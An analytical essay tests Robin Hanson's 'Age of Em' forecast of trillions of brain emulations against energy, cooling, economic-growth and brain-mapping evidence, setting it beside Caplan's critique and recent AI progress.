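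Here s is the speed of the gates, not of the em. Brains do many things in parallel, so a fast em can run on a large number of slow gates. But large energy savings would be hard to achieve this way. The best speed is the square root of p/q, so running gates a thousand times slower, and using a thousandth of the energy per operation, would be worthwhile only if hardware became a million times cheaper relative to energy. The city would also need a thousand times as many gates for the same output, and room to put them.

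### The power needed for a trillion minds

A human brain uses about 20 watts. At that efficiency, a trillion ems at human speed would use 20 terawatts, roughly as much power as all of humanity uses now. A trillion kilo-ems would use a thousand times more. Today's chips are less efficient than a brain. Carl Shulman, who studies how an economy run by AI might develop, suggested in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Shulman) that one Nvidia H100 chip may do about as much computing as a brain. The chip draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain.

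The next table shows a trillion kilo-ems in the same 15-kilometre city, with only the efficiency of their hardware varying. The last column assumes that water enters at freezing point and leaves near boiling, and ignores the extra heat that ice would absorb. None of the figures is Hanson's.

| Energy efficiency | Total power | Heat per square metre of ground | Cooling water per second |
|---|---|---|---|
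| Same as a brain | 20,000 terawatts | 113 megawatts | 48 million cubic metres |
| 1,000 times better | 20 terawatts | 113 kilowatts | 48,000 cubic metres |
| 1 million times better | 0.02 terawatts | 113 watts | 48 cubic metres |

The city in the first row would need more than 200 times the flow of the Amazon for cooling. The city in the second row would need about a quarter of the Amazon, and each square metre of its ground would give off about a hundred times as much heat as strong midday sunshine. An ordinary river could cool the city in the third row. Hanson expects reversible hardware to use "much less energy" than a brain at the same speed, but for the trillion-em city it would have to use thousands of times less. A city of a billion kilo-ems with brain-like efficiency would produce as much heat as the city in the second row, so many billions of ems are far easier to cool than trillions.

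Spreading the hardware out would make it easier to cool. Shulman estimated how many minds the whole Earth could power. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, thousands of times humanity's energy use. Capturing 5 or 10% of it would supply about a million watts for each person alive, enough to run 50,000 minds at 20 watts each. With eight billion people, that comes to 400 trillion minds at human speed.

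The same energy would run only 400 billion kilo-ems, which is within Hanson's "many billions". With hardware ten times as efficient as a brain, it would run four trillion. These figures favor large populations, since Shulman was calculating what the whole planet could sustain and did not try to fit it all into a few cities. Even so, trillions of kilo-ems would need either hardware more efficient than a brain or more energy than he thought Earth could comfortably supply.

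Shulman added that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth, but Hanson's ems would make little use of it. Even when Mars is closest, a radio signal takes about three minutes to reach it, which is more than two days for a kilo-em, and a spacecraft would take many subjective centuries.

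## Whether the population would have time to reach trillions

Even if a few cities could power and cool trillions of ems, factories would have to build all the hardware before the em era ended. A simple formula frames the question:

final population = starting population × 2^(time available ÷ doubling time)

Ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024, so a billion ems would become about a trillion. Hanson expects an em economy to double every month and the em era to last a year or two. If the population grows as fast as the economy, it would double 12 times in one year, multiplying by 4,096, and 24 times in two years, multiplying by nearly 17 million.

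The result also depends on the starting number of ems. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Restrepo's figure for the world's total computing power implies only about a million, even at the lowest estimate of the computing power a brain needs. The table illustrates how long each starting population would take to reach a trillion.

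| Starting population | Doublings needed | Doubling every month | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 75 years |
| 100 million | 13 | 13 months | 3.3 years | 100 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 months | 5 years | 150 years |
| 1 | 40 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 300 years |

If a single em's descendants doubled in number every month, they would take more than three years to reach a trillion, so the year or two that Hanson gives the em era has to begin when ems are already numerous.

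### Where the one-month figure comes from

Hanson supports the figure with two estimates, which Caplan quotes in his Econlib review. One is of how fast machines could copy themselves. Engineers had built 3D printers that could print about half of their own components in three days. Hanson reasons that if printers could make the other half as quickly, one could copy itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months.

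The missing half seriously weakens this comparison. A printer's electronics come from chip factories, which take far longer to build than a printer, and ems would need chips more than anything else.

The other estimate comes from history. By Hanson's rounded figures, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. Assuming a jump of similar size next time, Hanson gets a doubling time of one week to one month. The rounded figures give somewhat longer times, from about three weeks to nearly twelve. At twelve weeks per doubling, ten doublings would take more than two years, slightly longer than the whole era he describes. Hanson calls the historical estimate "only a weak clue".

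### Labour that factories can make

Economic theory offers a better reason to expect fast growth. Today, factories can make machines quickly but cannot make people to work with them. In the standard model described earlier, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 23%. Doubling them again costs twice as much and adds another 23%. If factories can double the workers as well, output doubles, and it can keep doubling while land, energy and raw materials last.

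The speed of ems has little effect on whether their population would have time to reach trillions. Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds would make the economy grow much faster. A faster em needs proportionally more hardware, so an investor gets the same labour for the same money.

Erdil and Besiroglu used this model to find when growth would become explosive, which they define as 30% a year or more. If a digital worker costs $15,000, the economy reaches that rate when people save about 20% of output, even without any new technology. Extending their calculation shows that, at the same savings rate, a digital worker would have to cost little more than $100 for the economy to double every month.

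Equipment would also have to pay for itself very quickly. In an economy that reinvested everything it produced and doubled every month, all the machines, buildings and em hardware could be worth only about six weeks of output. The model of the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts with capital worth two and a half years of output. Hanson expects ems to build less durable equipment and use more disposable products, which would help, but the change would have to be enormous.

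### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called the growth estimate Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, other regulation, natural resources and location. If ems were bad at even one crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He wrote that he would be "amazed" if an em economy even doubled the world's growth rate.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that one could have made the same argument against the shift from foraging to farming or from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He asked whether Caplan really thought nobody could do so again, when success might let a city or nation dominate the world.

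Caplan answered on Econlib that faster change meets more obstacles, so monthly doubling would require overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous even if ems arrived, and he predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson noted that Caplan seemed to accept what standard growth models imply about labour made in factories. Caplan objected that Hanson applied those models mechanically to a situation they were never designed for.

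If today's 15-year doubling time halved to 7.5 years, ten doublings would take 75 years, compared with ten months if the economy doubled monthly. Caplan is more convincing than Hanson about monthly doubling, because concrete would still take time to set and ships to cross oceans, no matter how many ems there were. The earlier jumps show that growth can speed up, but they don't show that it can reach any particular rate. However, Caplan's ceiling looks too low. China's economy grew by around 10% a year for three decades, which is about the rate that would amaze him, though China could adopt technology from richer countries.

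The em population could also grow much faster than the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years. If that continued, energy and other running costs fell equally fast, and ems spent a constant share of an economy that doubled every 7.5 years, the number of ems would double about every 1.9 years. A billion ems would become a trillion in about 19 years. So even if Caplan is right about economic growth, there could be trillions of ems within a generation, though not within a year or two.

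### Explosive growth and weak links

Other economic models also suggest much slower growth than monthly doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu describe one that Hanson himself published in 2001, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% a year to about 40% under conservative assumptions. Ten doublings at that rate would take 21 years.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
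|---|---|---|---|
| Today, by Hanson's figure | 4.7% | 15 years | 150 years |
| Half of today's doubling time | 9.7% | 7.5 years | 75 years |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Hanson's 2001 model | 40% | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| *The Age of Em* | about 410,000% | 1 month | 10 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They find that growth could keep accelerating if digital workers also produced new ideas, even though good ideas become harder to find. They warn against confidence in this because nobody has tested the models under similar conditions.

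Jones and Tonetti are more pessimistic because of what they call weak links. In their model, production needs many tasks, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If computers became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, such as everything a remote employee can do, output would rise by only 18%, because the remaining tasks would limit it.

They also simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has across American business, and income per person grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour. In a third calculation, 5% of tasks can never be automated. Automating everything else multiplies output by about 3.6, which is fewer than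 two of the ten doublings, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which humans get better at those tasks. Jones (2026) likewise concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Weak links are a strong objection to explosive growth from AI that can do only some jobs, but a weaker one to growth from ems, who by definition can do the mental work of the people they copy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has no stock of digital workers that grows through investment, and that adding one could ease the drag from slow-growing human labour. Ems would be such a stock, but to remove the weak links completely they would also need robot bodies good enough for physical work and customers willing to let them do it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of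 tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

The same argument continues over today's AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep exploding but consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% more reasonable. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in their prior beliefs. That was also true of Caplan and Hanson. Even 30% annual growth is far slower than monthly doubling.

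### How long the era would last

Slower growth would matter less if the em era lasted longer. Hanson bases his estimate that the era would last a year or two on the same comparison of past eras as his estimate of the doubling time, so if the em economy grew more slowly, the era would probably last longer too. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he describes ten doublings as at least ten subjective centuries for typical ems, long enough for an age of social change.

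In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson gave looser figures. He expected a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster", with another transition possible within a year or two. If "every few months" means every three, there would be time for four to eight doublings, which would turn a billion ems into 16 to 256 billion. That range fits "many billions" much better than "perhaps trillions".

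The em era could also end early if other AI took over the work. Hanson assumes that such AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. At the pace his informal survey of researchers suggested, the other half would take 100 to 200 years, or about 7 to 13 doublings of today's economy. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that ems would not speed up other AI relative to the rest of innovation. If AI therefore progressed as much with each doubling of the em economy as with each doubling of today's, it would catch up after 7 to 13 months, about the time a billion ems would need to become a trillion.

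If other AI were already 90% of the way there, the same calculation would leave only one to three doublings, so a billion ems would grow to about 2.5 to 6 billion before AI caught up. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) called slow progress in other AI one of the book's most important assumptions, and it is probably the most important one for the population figure.

### How far brain emulation has come

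Anders Sandberg, who wrote a roadmap for brain emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2008, considered emulation a formidable engineering problem that researchers could probably solve by extending existing technology. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that researchers had complete wiring diagrams of the nervous systems of a nematode worm and an adult fruit fly, but had mapped only about a cubic millimetre each of the mouse and human brains in comparable detail. The human sample was about 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

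The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

A map is also not enough to show how a brain works. No one has recorded the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and researchers still cannot reliably infer what a neuron does from its connections.

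In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. The model has 139,255 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The simulated fly can walk, turn and groom its antennae, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. Even an em that existed for only an hour would have to remember what its employer had asked it to do.

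Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they intend to spend five years collecting training data and that the twin's feasibility remains in question. None of these projects suggests that a human em is close.

### AI without scanned brains

Other AI has advanced much faster. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), AI systems can often complete enormous software projects when the results are easy to check. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought making AI agents work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts. Tabarrok (2026),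 in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, though he still does physical chores such as unloading the dishwasher.

Hanson's assumption has therefore failed for much of the work he expected ems to do. AI is well past halfway to human ability in programming and mathematics, while the best brain emulation is of a fly and cannot remember. AI is further behind in physical work, but ems would also need good robots for that. Ems could still arrive sooner than today's progress suggests, because AI is making brain mapping cheaper. They would then have to compete with AI, and an employer would copy an em only if it did some job better or more cheaply than AI.

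In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that ems would arrive before human-level artificial software. He thought that brains integrate their abilities in a way that such software, built from separate modules, could not match for a long time without unrealistically large investments. He even expected ems to take back jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. AI companies have since made enormous investments, and large neural networks can do a wide range of mental work without copying anyone's brain.

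Hanson's later post was less committed to ems. He still expected AI to cause the next great transition, sometime in the next few centuries, though "perhaps also in more alien forms" than brain emulations. He has not abandoned the scenario: in 2026 he gave a talk titled "The Age of Em" at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

### Copyable workers that are not ems

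Much of the population argument applies to any AI that can replace a worker. Copying such an AI costs almost nothing, so the supply can grow as fast as factories make chips, and competition pushes pay towards the cost of hardware. The case for faster growth and Caplan's bottlenecks also apply. Erdil and Besiroglu's whole argument is about AI and doesn't assume that anyone scans a brain.

AI workers could multiply faster than ems. Each em would keep needing about as much computation as the original brain, because nobody would understand its brain well enough to redesign it, whereas engineers can make other AI more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition every 9 to 16 months. If the computing needed to run AI workers fell at a similar rate, the same chips could support roughly a thousand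 times as many workers after 8 to 13 years, without any economic growth.

Hanson's head count is much harder to apply to AI models. An em is a copy of one person, with that person's memories and a speed comparable to a human's. An AI model can handle thousands of conversations at once, start and stop agents for parts of a task, and store their notes in a shared file. The total could be anything from a few to billions, depending on whether one counts the models, the running copies or the amount of human work they replace. A language model trained on someone's writing would not be an em either. Zanichelli and colleagues, drawing on Sandberg, explain that a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct its author's brain. A model trained on the diary would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out.
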